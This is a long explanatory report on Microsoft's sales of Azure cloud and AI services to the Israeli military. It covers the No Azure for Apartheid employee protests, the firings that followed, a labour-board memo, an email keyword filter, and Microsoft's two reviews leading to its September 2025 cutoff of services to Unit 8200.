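# Microsoft leadership's response to employee protests over Israeli military use of Azure

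## What Microsoft sold the Israeli military and how employees came to object

Since 2024 a group of current and former Microsoft employees called No Azure for Apartheid has campaigned for the company to stop selling cloud computing and artificial intelligence to the Israeli military. Microsoft's leaders fired employees who disrupted company events, ordered two reviews of the sales, and in September 2025 cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The dispute grew out of the war in Gaza, which began after Hamas militants attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking more than 250 hostages. By February 2025 more than 50,000 people had died in Gaza and Lebanon, according to their health ministries.

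Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform. Customers rent storage and computing power in Microsoft's data centres and pay for what they use. They can also rent finished AI services, including translation, speech-to-text conversion and the language models of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which Microsoft has reportedly invested about $13 billion. Microsoft publicly names its customer as the Israel Ministry of Defense (IMOD), which buys for the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). The IDF unit most relevant here is Unit 8200, which intercepts and analyses communications. The Guardian, quoted in Law in Action's *Big Tech and Military*, describes the unit's remit as equivalent to that of the US National Security Agency. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, and that report prompted Microsoft's second review.

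Three Microsoft executives appear repeatedly in this report. Satya Nadella is chief executive. Brad Smith, who announced the September 2025 cutoff, is vice chair and president, according to Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025). Mustafa Suleyman led the consumer AI business when an employee interrupted his talk at the company's fiftieth-anniversary event in April 2025.

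### The contracts

Microsoft said nothing publicly about its wartime sales to the Israeli military until May 2025, when it acknowledged them in an unsigned blog post, according to an Associated Press (AP) story carried by Fortune. Until then, outsiders relied on two press investigations. The Guardian published the first in January 2025 with +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. It drew on leaked commercial records from Israel's Ministry of Defense and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, some of which Drop Site News had obtained. It appeared in +972 Magazine as *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* and in the Guardian as *Revealed* (Davies and Abraham, 2025). The AP's *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) followed in February and drew on internal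 company data and interviews with Israeli officers and technology workers.

Microsoft's relationship with the Israeli military was decades old by then. A longer version of the AP investigation, the Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel's warfare*, describes a three-year, $133 million contract between Microsoft and IMOD that began in 2021. The contract made IMOD the company's second-largest military customer, after the United States. The IDF's agreements covered at least 635 subscriptions (the accounts through which a customer buys services), each under the name of a division, unit, base or project code word. At least nine Microsoft employees in Israel worked only on the IDF's account, including a senior executive who had served 14 years in Unit 8200.

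In the same year Microsoft lost Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion tender to move the computer systems of Israel's ministries and security bodies to the cloud, to Google and Amazon. IMOD still bought from Microsoft. According to the leaked files, the company kept the ministry's "special and complex systems", including sensitive work that no other cloud provider handled. IMOD also kept its licences for Office and Windows, as the business daily Globes reported in The Jerusalem Post in May 2026. Globes describes Microsoft as the only one of the three big cloud companies without a special agreement with the Israeli government, and reports a belief in the industry that Google and Amazon accepted terms that make it hard for them to cancel. If that is right, losing the tender left Microsoft's executives freer to stop selling than their competitors were, and gave protest at Microsoft a better chance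 of changing something.

A further contract came to light only in September 2026, when Shehadi (2026) reported in *Revealed*, for the news site Middle East Eye, that Israeli government documents showed Microsoft had signed a deal of about $125 million in 2024. *Soykırımın teknoloji ayağı*, a Turkish summary of that report by Haksöz Haber, an outlet openly hostile to Israel, puts the sum at $125.4 million, describes the deal as a software licence agreement and traces it to a list of IMOD's purchase commitments in the finance ministry's budget report for 2024. Microsoft did not confirm which services the contract covered, so the sum cannot reliably be added to the Azure figures.

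### What the IDF bought, and how much

Units of Israel's air, ground and naval forces bought Azure services. Besides Unit 8200, +972 Magazine lists Unit 81, which builds surveillance equipment for the intelligence services; the Sapir Unit, which runs the Military Intelligence Directorate's computers; and the Military Advocate General's Corps, the IDF's legal arm. Microsoft's technology also supported Rolling Stone, the IDF's system for keeping a register of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank and managing their movements.

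The most sensitive name on the list is the air force's Ofek Unit, which keeps the "target bank", a database of potential targets for lethal strikes. The two accounts of the same leak differ on what Ofek used. +972 Magazine counts it among the users of Azure, while Davies and Abraham report only that it used Microsoft's communications and messaging systems during the Gaza offensive. The published material does not establish that Ofek ran the target database on Azure. Doing so would tie Microsoft far more closely to the bombing than supplying the unit's messaging.

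Translation made up about half of the AI services that IMOD bought in an average month of the war's first year. According to +972 Magazine, OpenAI's GPT-4, the language model then behind ChatGPT, made up about a quarter, but Davies and Abraham put OpenAI's share at a quarter only "at one stage in 2024". The rest included speech-to-text and a tool for analysing documents. OpenAI told the reporters that it had no partnership with the IDF, which was true in the sense that the IDF bought the models through Azure. In January 2024 OpenAI had removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy.

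Between October 2023 and June 2024, IMOD also agreed to buy 19,000 hours of engineering support and consulting from Microsoft for about $10 million, a little over $500 an hour. Drop Site News's own story on the documents, *The Israeli military is one of Microsoft's top AI customers* (reposted by the group Palestina Komitee), reported that a further $30 million of support projects were under consideration in 2024. Some of the engineers advised remotely and others worked on military bases. One intelligence officer who had worked with Azure staff before the war described them as "people who are already working with the unit".

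The IDF's use of AI services rose steeply once the war began. Compared with September 2023, it was seven times as high in October and 64 times as high by March 2024. Storage use grew more slowly, with a monthly average 60 per cent higher in the first six months of the war than in the four months before it. Col. Racheli Dembinsky, who commands the IDF's central computing unit, said at a conference in 2024 that the ground invasion had overwhelmed the IDF's own systems, so it went to "the civilian world" for more capacity.

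The AP calculated a larger increase for March 2024. By its reading of the company data, the IDF's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology that month was nearly 200 times its pre-war level. By July 2024, the data the IDF stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), about 350 times the space needed to store every book in the Library of Congress.

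The multiples of 64 and 200 are compatible because they use different baselines. The January investigation compared March 2024 with the whole of September 2023. The AP compared it with the time around the last week before the attack (its phrase, "before the week leading up to", leaves the exact period unclear), and one quiet week can fall well below a monthly average. The two teams may also have counted different services. The starting point was probably low, since the IDF began buying GPT-4 only in August 2023, and growth from a low base produces large multiples. Both figures are good evidence that the IDF took up these tools suddenly and in wartime, but they reveal little about how much it used in absolute terms, for which the 13.6 petabytes are a better guide.

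Neither set of figures shows how the IDF used a given service. Hours of translation, for example, could have gone to intercepted calls or supply manuals. The strongest hint in the leaked records is that about a third of the purchases were for "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to the internet or other public networks. The reporters reasonably inferred that this made combat and intelligence use more likely, but the records do not confirm it.

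Nearly all the people who have described the purpose of the purchases did so anonymously. Two sources in Unit 8200 confirmed to +972 Magazine that military intelligence had bought Azure storage and AI services for intelligence gathering. An intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the IDF used Azure to compile phone calls, texts and audio messages from mass surveillance, which it then transcribed and translated. Officers could search that material for patterns, such as one person giving another directions, and check the results against the IDF's own targeting systems to pinpoint a location. On this account, the IDF used Azure to prepare intelligence rather than to choose targets directly, but another officer had seen targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translation of Arabic into Hebrew.

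The IDF declined to answer the AP's detailed questions about commercial AI products. It said in a general statement that its AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy", that analysts and senior officers examine each target independently, and that the tools had often helped reduce civilian casualties. In August 2024 it had told +972 Magazine that none of its classified information went to civilian providers, which is hard to reconcile with what the officers described. Microsoft declined to comment on either investigation.

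### The campaign begins

Employees began objecting well before any of these figures were public. In the first months of the war they focused on Microsoft's public statements, and more than 1,000 signed a petition asking the company to call for a ceasefire. Over 2024 their attention moved to its sales to the Israeli military, the organiser Hossam Nasr told the Guardian in a report that AURDIP reposted as *Microsoft faces growing unrest over role in Israel's war on Gaza*. Middle East Eye dates the founding of No Azure for Apartheid to late 2023, but in an interview for The New Arab's *Ex-Microsoft employees expose company's role in Gaza genocide* (2025), Nasr puts the formal launch in May 2024. Common Dreams says the group released its petition internally that same month, timed to the anniversary of the Nakba, the Palestinian name for the mass displacement of 1948. A few colleagues were probably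 already working together before they launched the campaign publicly.

The group made four demands, which No Azure for Apartheid's *Microsoft*, an online appeal, sets out:

1. Microsoft should end all Azure contracts and partnerships with the Israeli military and government.
2. It should disclose all its ties to the Israeli state, military and technology industry, and submit them to an independent audit against its own Global Human Rights Statement.
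3. It should publicly endorse an immediate and permanent ceasefire.
4. It should protect employees and uphold free speech.

The first of these covers the whole Israeli government, including civilian ministries as well as the IDF, so Microsoft could not satisfy it by dropping a particular unit or use. The second holds the company to a standard it had written for itself. By August 2025 the petition had more than 2,000 employee signatures, according to Arab News' *Fired employees accuse Microsoft of complicity in Gaza genocide* (2025).

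Most of what is known about how managers responded in the early months comes from the organisers. Abdo Mohamed, a data scientist and co-founder, told The New Arab that on the day of the launch someone filed a top-severity technical ticket against the petition, a category meant for failures affecting several regions. He said the company also took down internal links to the petition. Nasr added that when the organisers pointed out that the policy on such links required staff to consult the owner first, the company agreed and then amended the policy. Mohamed also said that managers passed over the group's questions at staff meetings even when colleagues had voted them to the top. Microsoft's general position is that it provides "many avenues for all voices to be heard". Some employees spoke out in support of Israel and said that pro-Palestinian colleagues had made them feel unsafe.

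### The vigil and the town hall

On 24 October 2024 Nasr and Mohamed held an unauthorised lunchtime vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Microsoft dismissed both by phone that evening. *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* (O'Brien, 2024) quotes the company as saying it had "ended the employment of some individuals in accordance with internal policy". Microsoft declined to give details, citing privacy. The two men argued that the vigil resembled the charity drives for people in need that Microsoft approves. Mohamed, an Egyptian citizen, had two months to find an employer to take over his work visa or face deportation.

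Nasr told the AP that the vigil was meant to honour "the victims of the Palestinian genocide in Gaza" and to draw attention to Microsoft's part in it. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies.

Nasr believes Microsoft had wanted to get rid of him for some time. He said it had already withheld his raise and bonus, barred him from posting on internal platforms and sent him to 13 training courses in two weeks. He also said that Stop Antisemitism, a watchdog group that had earlier urged Nadella to act against him, announced his dismissal on social media more than an hour before Microsoft called him. The group did not immediately respond when the AP asked how it knew. Microsoft did not say which policy the two had broken, so outsiders cannot tell whether it fired them for an unapproved gathering or for the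 months of campaigning before it. Earlier in 2024, Google had fired more than 50 workers after protests against its Israeli contract, Project Nimbus, including sit-ins at its offices.

The press investigations gave the campaign evidence it had lacked. When the AP published its findings on 18 February 2025, an employee posted them in an internal forum for questions to senior leaders, and more than a dozen others asked whether Microsoft was breaking its own principles on human rights and AI. Six days later, Nadella presented new products at a staff meeting in Redmond that was streamed live to the whole company. While he spoke, five employees standing about 15 feet away revealed T-shirts that together spelled out "Does Our Code Kill Kids, Satya?" *Microsoft hit with worker protest over its sale of AI* (Biesecker, 2025) reports that Nadella kept talking without acknowledging them as two men tapped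 them on the shoulder and led them out.

The AP's story described an Israeli airstrike in November 2023 that hit a family's car in southern Lebanon and killed three girls and their grandmother. An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that AI had helped pinpoint every target in the past three years, and that in this case it had probably identified a house before people decided to strike. The IDF denied using AI in the strike itself and would not say whether AI had helped select the target. Nothing in the AP's account ties a Microsoft product to that strike, so the available evidence could not settle the question on the shirts. Microsoft did not address the question. It said in a statement that employees must raise concerns without disrupting business and that it asks those who do disrupt it "to relocate". It did not answer when the AP asked whether the five would face discipline.

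## The April 2025 anniversary protests and the dismissals that followed

On Friday 4 April 2025, less than six weeks after five employees displayed their T-shirts at Nadella's staff meeting, two software engineers interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary celebration in Redmond. The company was livestreaming the event, and its co-founder Bill Gates and former chief executive Steve Ballmer were among the guests.

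### The two interruptions

Ibtihal Aboussad worked in Microsoft's AI division, from its Canadian headquarters in Toronto. Suleyman was presenting new AI product features when she walked towards the stage, shouting "Mustafa, shame on you." She told him that Microsoft "sells AI weapons to the Israeli military" and called him a war profiteer. Suleyman paused and said, "Thank you for your protest, I hear you," according to O'Brien's *Microsoft workers say they've been fired after 50th anniversary protest over Israel* (2025). Reuters' *Microsoft AI CEO's remarks interrupted by pro-Palestinian protester* gives the reply as "I hear your protest, thank you," so he may have answered twice. Aboussad went on shouting that he and "all of Microsoft" had blood on their hands. She threw a keffiyeh, a scarf that symbolizes support for Palestinians, onto the stage before security staff led her out.

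Vaniya Agrawal interrupted a later session with Nadella, Gates and Ballmer on stage. According to The Tribune, it was the first public appearance together since 2014 by the three men who have run Microsoft. The Jerusalem Post quotes Agrawal as saying "50,000 Palestinians have been murdered by Microsoft technology." Gates chuckled, said "alright" and returned to the discussion, The Verge reported. A larger rally was taking place outside.

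Both women claimed more than the evidence supported. The leaked records and the officers' accounts linked Azure closely to the war, but that does not make Microsoft's products weapons. Nobody has shown that the products caused all of the deaths, or any known share of them.

After her interruption, each woman emailed executives and thousands of colleagues. Aboussad wrote that she "did not sign up to write code that violates human rights" and linked to the No Azure for Apartheid petition. Agrawal told colleagues that "by working for this company, we are all complicit" and that her last day would be 11 April. In a note introducing Agrawal's *Why I'm Leaving Microsoft* (2025), the campaign explained that it had helped write both emails in advance. It also said that Microsoft quickly blocked replies, forwards and reactions to them. Both women lost access to their work accounts soon after the protest,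 and by Sunday afternoon neither had heard whether she still had a job.

### How each engineer left

On Monday 7 April, a human resources representative told Aboussad on a call that Microsoft was firing her immediately. *Microsoft terminates jobs of engineers who protested use of AI products* (2025), a CNBC report carried by NBC San Diego, quotes the grounds from documents CNBC saw: "just cause, wilful misconduct, disobedience or wilful neglect of duty." Microsoft told Aboussad that her email to executives amounted to an admission of deliberate misconduct and that immediate dismissal was "the only appropriate response."

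Microsoft also complained that she had "not apologized to the company," according to longer extracts from the letter that The Verge obtained and *Microsoft 50th anniversary protesters fired* (Endicott, 2025) reprinted. Another passage describes the interruption as happening "earlier today," which suggests that Microsoft drafted at least part of the letter that Friday. If the complaint about the apology dates from the same day, Microsoft had given her only a few hours to apologize, and she had no access to her work email for most of that time.

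Agrawal had given two weeks' notice before the protest. On the Monday after the protest, a manager emailed her that Microsoft had decided to make her resignation "immediately effective today."

Agrawal's case is why accounts differ on how many people Microsoft fired. A company spokesperson told The Jerusalem Post that one employee had been fired and another had resigned. The campaign had announced Agrawal's resignation on the Friday, but on the Monday it said that both women had been "officially fired," in a statement quoted in TheWrap's *Microsoft Fires 2 Engineers Who Protested Tech Company's Israeli Military AI Contracts*. Business Today's *'Farewell and free Palestine'* (2025) reported that both had resigned, which is wrong about Aboussad. Microsoft fired Aboussad. Agrawal resigned, and the company cut her notice short by four days.

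### Whether employees had another way to be heard

Microsoft defended the dismissal by saying that Aboussad could have raised her concerns "confidentially" with her manager or with Global Employee Relations, the department that handles staff complaints. It also said that protest must not disrupt business and that she had designed her conduct "to gain notoriety and cause maximum disruption." Aboussad had already written in her email that she had watched Microsoft "quell and suppress any dissent" from colleagues who tried to raise the issue, and that there was "no other way to make our voices heard."

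The charge that the women wanted attention is largely true, and the campaign hardly disputes it. One of its members told Democracy Now! (2025) that the group felt there should be no celebration while Microsoft played "an active role in the genocide." The two engineers had coordinated their interruptions. The day before, the Boycott, Divestment and Sanctions movement, which organises economic pressure on Israel, had called for a boycott of Microsoft's Xbox games business, and the campaign said this had "fueled" its protesters. But "notoriety" suggests a wish for personal fame, and Microsoft offered no evidence of that.

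No one disputes that the protests were disruptive, but Microsoft's public account of its rule was incomplete. Its spokesperson said that when a protest disrupts business, "we ask participants to relocate," and did not mention that participants might lose their jobs. Employees could have guessed this from the dismissals after the October 2024 vigil.

The argument about confidential channels is the weakest of the three. By April 2025 the petition had been circulating inside the company for almost a year, and employees had questioned senior leaders in an internal forum and at staff meetings. None of this had produced a public answer or a known change to any contract. Microsoft did not acknowledge its wartime sales to the Israeli military until 15 May, almost six weeks after the anniversary. A confidential talk with a manager may settle a grievance about pay or a colleague, but few managers have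 any say over a contract with a foreign defence ministry. Microsoft later added an anonymous channel for concerns of this kind.

The protesters' claim of suppression is also too strong, at least for this period. On the available evidence, Microsoft's leaders mostly let employees speak but did not answer them. The best independent evidence is a legal memo that lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces labour law in private companies, wrote in July 2026 about the vigil dismissals. The memo, *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026), describes an employee, whose name is redacted, who regularly emailed senior leaders and posted internally about the war from 2023. Microsoft disciplined this person for two offensive comments but did not penalise the other messages, and it took no action over the petition or the launch of the campaign.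 The memo covers only one employee and does not test the organisers' claims about deleted comments and removed links.

### The Build conference and the blocked emails

The next protests came at Build, Microsoft's annual conference for software developers, which opened in Seattle on 19 May 2025. Four days earlier, the company had published a statement saying its first review found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. Joe Lopez, a software engineer, shouted at Nadella in the opening minutes of the keynote, and staff escorted him out. He then sent a mass email calling the company's statement a "bold-faced lie." Microsoft fired him. According to the campaign, he received a termination letter that he could not open.

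Protesters disrupted at least three executives' talks that week, and Microsoft briefly cut the sound on a livestream (Associated Press, *Microsoft fires worker who protested company's deal with Israeli military*, 2025). After protesters interrupted a session by Neta Haiby, Microsoft's head of security for AI, she switched to the wrong screen and showed the audience private messages about Walmart's plans to use Microsoft's AI (Nolan, *Microsoft is reducing 'politically focused emails'*, 2025). This gave Microsoft's complaint about disruption to its business more substance than it had at the anniversary, where Suleyman paused his talk and Gates carried on.

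On Wednesday 21 May, employees noticed that some of their emails were not arriving. They sent test messages to find out why, and The Intercept (2025) reviewed them. Emails containing "Palestine," "Gaza," "apartheid" or "genocide" arrived hours late or not at all. Emails containing "Israel," "Palestinian" or a deliberate misspelling of "Palestine" went through. The pattern suggests an automatic filter matching a short list of exact words.

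Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw said that people had sent political emails to tens of thousands of employees over the previous couple of days. He called mass emails unrelated to work inappropriate and confirmed that Microsoft had tried to limit them to staff who had opted in to a forum for such topics. Lopez had sent a mass email that week. Microsoft could have targeted mass emails by filtering on the number of recipients, but staff said that the filter also caught messages to small groups and to human resources, according to HR Grapevine's *Microsoft staff raise alarm over Gaza email content delays* (2025).

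If staff are right that the filter affected emails to human resources, it undercut Microsoft's reasoning for dismissing Aboussad. In April the company had told her that she should have raised her concerns with her manager or employee relations. Six weeks later, an employee who emailed such a complaint could not be sure it would arrive if it contained the word "Gaza". The evidence comes from employees' own tests and statements, and it is unclear how long the filter ran. But Microsoft did not deny filtering by keyword, and the episode supports the charge of suppression better than anything documented before the anniversary.

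### The encampment and the sit-in

In August 2025 the protests moved onto the Redmond campus. The Guardian had just published its report on Unit 8200's phone recordings, and on 15 August Microsoft had announced its second review. The campaign considered a review inadequate. On 19 August about 35 people occupied a plaza between office buildings and left when Microsoft asked them to. They returned the next day with tents, blocked a pedestrian bridge and poured red paint over the large Microsoft sign. The protesters called online for a "worker intifada," a phrase that recalls the Palestinian uprisings against Israeli occupation.

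This time the protesters refused to leave. Police arrested 18 people on charges including trespassing, malicious mischief, resisting arrest and obstruction, and said that the protesters had become aggressive. The Associated Press' *Microsoft employee protests lead to 18 arrests* (2025) and the Seattle Times report by Freeman and Halverson use the police figure, while GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, counted 20. Microsoft said that one of the protesters was a current employee and that it had previously fired three others, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft fires 2 employees arrested during pro-Palestine protest*.

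On Sunday 24 August, protesters kayaked on Lake Washington to the homes of Smith and Nadella. Two days later, seven people got into the building where Microsoft's top executives work and occupied Smith's office. They locked arms, pushed furniture against the door, demanded talks with the company's leaders and streamed the occupation live on Twitch. Police removed and arrested them, then later released them. *Microsoft fires two employee protesters who occupied its president's office*, a report by The Verge, names five of the seven. Anna Hattle and Riki Fameli were current Microsoft engineers. Agrawal, Nasr and Lopez had left the company after earlier protests but stayed active in the campaign.

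Smith called reporters to the same office a few hours later. He said such actions were "not necessary in order to get us to pay attention" and distracted from "the real dialogue" with employee groups, including those aligned with Israelis and with Palestinians. He stressed that only two of the seven worked for Microsoft, and argued that the campaign did not represent the company's workforce. He said people were free to protest in public spaces, even "in a kayak on a public lake outside my house," but that storming a building and locking others out of an office was "not OK."

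Smith also conceded more than Microsoft usually had. He said the Guardian "did a fair job," that some of its report was false and some true, and that much of it "now needs to be tested." He confirmed that in April a member of Microsoft's security staff had emailed the local FBI office to ask what it knew about protests planned in the Seattle area, as Bloomberg had reported that morning. He said the "vast majority" of the company's work for the IDF protected Israel's cybersecurity. Microsoft has published no breakdown that would let outsiders check this, and the purchases in the leaked records were mainly storage, translation and other AI services.

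The protesters answered at a press conference on Thursday 28 August. According to a second GeekWire report, Hattle said the group had sent its petition, signed by more than 2,000 employees, to every Microsoft executive in May and had received no response. Smith was right that the signatories were a small part of the workforce, about 1 per cent of more than 200,000 people, but they far outnumbered the handful who broke into his office.

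The dates partly support his claim that the protests were unnecessary. Microsoft ordered its second review four days before the encampment began, so neither the encampment nor the sit-in can have caused it. But the dates do not support his case for "real dialogue" either. Employees had been raising the same subject internally for more than a year, but the company acted in August because of a newspaper investigation.

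The two sides also disagreed about whether the protesters had left phones behind deliberately. Smith accused them of planting crude listening devices, which he described to The National (2025) and other outlets as "cell phones hidden in couches and behind books." Nasr said the phones had fallen out of their pockets during the arrests, and asked for them back. A phone is unlikely to fall behind a book by accident, but only Smith has described where the phones were. None of the charges GeekWire lists concerns eavesdropping, though its list may be incomplete.

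Microsoft fired Hattle and Fameli on 27 August for the "unlawful break-in at the executive offices." It said one of them had also joined other campus demonstrations and been arrested twice. The campaign said the two lost access to their accounts and then learned of their dismissal by voicemail. Fameli had worked on Azure's storage systems, the kind of service at issue in the Guardian's report. On 28 August, Microsoft announced that it had also fired Nisreen Jaradat and Julius Shan. The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company's ties to Israel* also covered these two dismissals.

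The second pair, Jaradat and Shan, were fired for less serious conduct. They were not in Smith's office, since Hattle and Fameli were the only current employees there. Microsoft said it fired them for breaking company policies, including by "participating in recent on-site demonstrations that created significant safety concerns." Since April the company had fired six people and shortened Agrawal's notice. The first two people fired had interrupted executives on stage. By the end of August, Microsoft was also firing people for joining a campus demonstration, although this one had involved property damage and arrests.

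### Legal action by dismissed workers

Microsoft dismissed one or two employees after each protest. Google had dismissed more workers at a time over Project Nimbus in 2024, and those workers filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board to try to get their jobs back.

A similar charge, filed against Microsoft on 22 April 2025, concerns the two employees it dismissed after the October 2024 vigil. US law protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection," which broadly means acting to improve their pay, conditions or situation at work. The NLRB's Seattle office asked the agency's legal advisers whether the vigil qualified. They replied on 10 July 2026 that it did not, and that the dismissals were therefore lawful.

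The lawyers' memo gives a reason that Microsoft had not given publicly in 2024. Security staff had told the organisers that they could not hold the event on campus, because Microsoft had not authorised it, an outside organisation was sponsoring it and the organisers had advertised it to non-employees. Security repeatedly asked the organisers to use public land nearby, but they held the event on campus anyway. Microsoft fired them for breaking company policy and ignoring security's instructions. The lawyers found too little evidence to support Nasr's suspicion that this was a pretext for punishing the earlier campaigning.

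The case depended on the event's purpose. According to the memo, the organisers wanted to draw attention to Gaza, raise money for relief and press Microsoft to cut ties with Israel. The invitation linked to a toolkit that linked to the petition, which included a demand about employees' safety, but the lawyers considered that connection too indirect. The employee who brought the charge also argued that ties to Israel could damage Microsoft's reputation, then its finances, and eventually its workers' pay. The lawyers rejected this too, writing that under earlier NLRB decisions the law does not protect attempts to change a company's products or overall direction, even if they might affect its finances.

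That last point applies well beyond the vigil, because the campaign mainly aims to change whom Microsoft sells to. Workers dismissed in 2025 would face the same objection, and most of them had also interrupted a speech or occupied an office. Experts quoted in Law360's *Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections For Political Protest* said the case illustrates how hard it is for workers to bring political advocacy under federal labour law. Redmond (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, read the memo in much the same way. The memo is legal advice, not a ruling by the board. The lawyers told the Seattle office to dismiss the charge unless the employee withdrew it, and no public report has confirmed that either has happened.

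A second charge against Microsoft in Redmond, also alleging retaliation, was filed on 6 May 2025, a month after the anniversary dismissals. The NLRB's online case file, *Microsoft Corporation* (2025), lists the charge as open but does not identify who filed it, so any link to the protests is unconfirmed. There is no known lawsuit by a worker dismissed in 2025.

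## Two reviews and the September 2025 cutoff of services

While Microsoft was firing protesters in the spring of 2025, it was also investigating their complaint. On 15 May Microsoft (2025) announced that it had reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm for further fact-finding. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI technologies "to target or harm people" in Gaza, or that IMOD had broken the terms of service. Those terms require human oversight of AI and controls on who can use it, and forbid using the services to inflict harm.

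### What the first review could and could not find

Microsoft also disclosed that in the weeks after 7 October 2023 it gave the Israeli government "limited emergency support" beyond its ordinary contracts to help rescue hostages. It said it had approved some requests and refused others, and had respected the privacy of civilians in Gaza while doing so. It did not say what the help consisted of or which requests it had refused, so outsiders cannot check these claims.

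Microsoft said it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers, or the Israeli government's cloud operations that run through other providers. A failure to find misuse is good evidence that none occurred only if the review would probably have found it. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the IDF misused Microsoft's products. A clean result should lower that estimate to about 9 per cent if the review had a 90 per cent chance of catching misuse, but only to about 44 per cent if it had a 20 per cent chance.

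Nobody outside Microsoft can say how likely its review was to catch misuse. The company later said that it does not open customer content in this kind of investigation, even when the content is on Azure. It had not mentioned this further limit in May.

Microsoft did not name the outside firm or publish its report. It also would not say whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military, according to *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025). The group No Azure for Apartheid asked for the full report, and Nasr called the statement a "PR stunt". Cindy Cohn, who directed the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was glad of "a little bit of transparency" but found the statement hard to reconcile with events in Gaza. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University was more struck that a company was "dictating terms of use"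 to a government at war, terms that Microsoft enforced four months later.

### The August 2025 investigation

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites leaked internal Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources.

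The project dated back to a meeting at Microsoft's headquarters in late 2021 between Nadella and Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander. The unit's own servers could then hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it had classed as suspects, but Sariel wanted to keep far more. After a wave of stabbings in 2015, many by teenagers unknown to the security services, an officer who served under Sariel said his response was to start "tracking everyone, all the time".

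According to the investigation, Nadella supported a plan to give the unit a "customized and segregated area" within Azure. Microsoft engineers, some of them veterans of Unit 8200, then worked with the unit every day so that it could use the cloud from its own bases. The unit told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70 per cent of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. Microsoft estimated in 2023 that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

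Israeli officials saw a risk in storing the material abroad. In 2022 the Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws, which require companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. It also noted that the Netherlands was working on a similar law, but the project went ahead.

Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza and that it often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. An officer who had recently served there said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, the archive was where "they find the excuse". Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. All of these people spoke anonymously, and nothing published links a particular strike or arrest to a call stored on Azure.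 The evidence for the storage itself is stronger because it includes documents as well as witnesses.

Microsoft said that its work with Unit 8200, including the 2021 meeting, concerned cybersecurity. According to a spokesperson, Nadella attended the meeting for only ten minutes. The company said it had never been aware of "the surveillance of civilians or collection of their cell phone conversations" through its services, and it denied that its leaders had supported such a project.

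The leaked documents are consistent with part of this denial. The summaries of the 2021 meeting do not mention Palestinians, and no published document shows that Nadella knew what the unit meant to store. But they also record that he called the partnership "critical" and promised resources for it, which he could have done in ten minutes. One intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had heard that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out", the source said. There is therefore stronger evidence that someone at Microsoft could have guessed what the unit was storing than that Nadella knew.

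The IDF first replied that it worked with civilian companies under legally supervised agreements and in accordance with international law. After publication, it denied that Microsoft was helping, or had ever helped, it store or process data. This denial is hard to believe because Microsoft had said in May that it sold IMOD cloud services, which store and process data.

### How large the archive was

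The best-known figure from the investigation is 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, which the reporters equated to about 200 million hours of audio. Smaller amounts were in Ireland and Israel. The reporters' conversion works out to about 57.5 megabytes per hour, or 128 kilobits a second. That is a common setting for MP3 music files, and telephone audio usually needs half as much or less. The reporters therefore appear to have converted the storage total into a more familiar unit rather than counted recordings.

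The 11,500 terabytes also included Israeli military data in general. Dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft, and the reporters said they could not tell how much of the total belonged to Unit 8200. In September the Guardian put the intercepted calls alone at "as much as 8,000 terabytes", in a report the Irish Examiner carried as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. At the same 57.5 megabytes an hour, that would be about 139 million hours. The 8,000-terabyte figure is the better one for the archive, though it is an upper estimate from anonymous sources.

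"A million calls an hour" is even less reliable as a measurement. Sources in the unit described it as a mantra that captured the project's ambition. Taken literally, it would mean 24 million calls a day, but the Guardian says only that the system collected "millions" of calls made each day. JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* presented the slogan as the system's capacity, a claim the original reporting does not support.

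### How the second review worked

On 15 August, nine days after the investigation appeared, Microsoft announced a second review, saying that the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations". It appointed the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consulting firm. Microsoft also said that its standard terms of service prohibited storing phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

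The investigators worked from Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open any of IMOD's files. Such records can still reveal a good deal. A cloud company charges customers by what they use, so it has to know how much storage each subscription uses. It also has to know which services a customer runs and which data centres hold the data.

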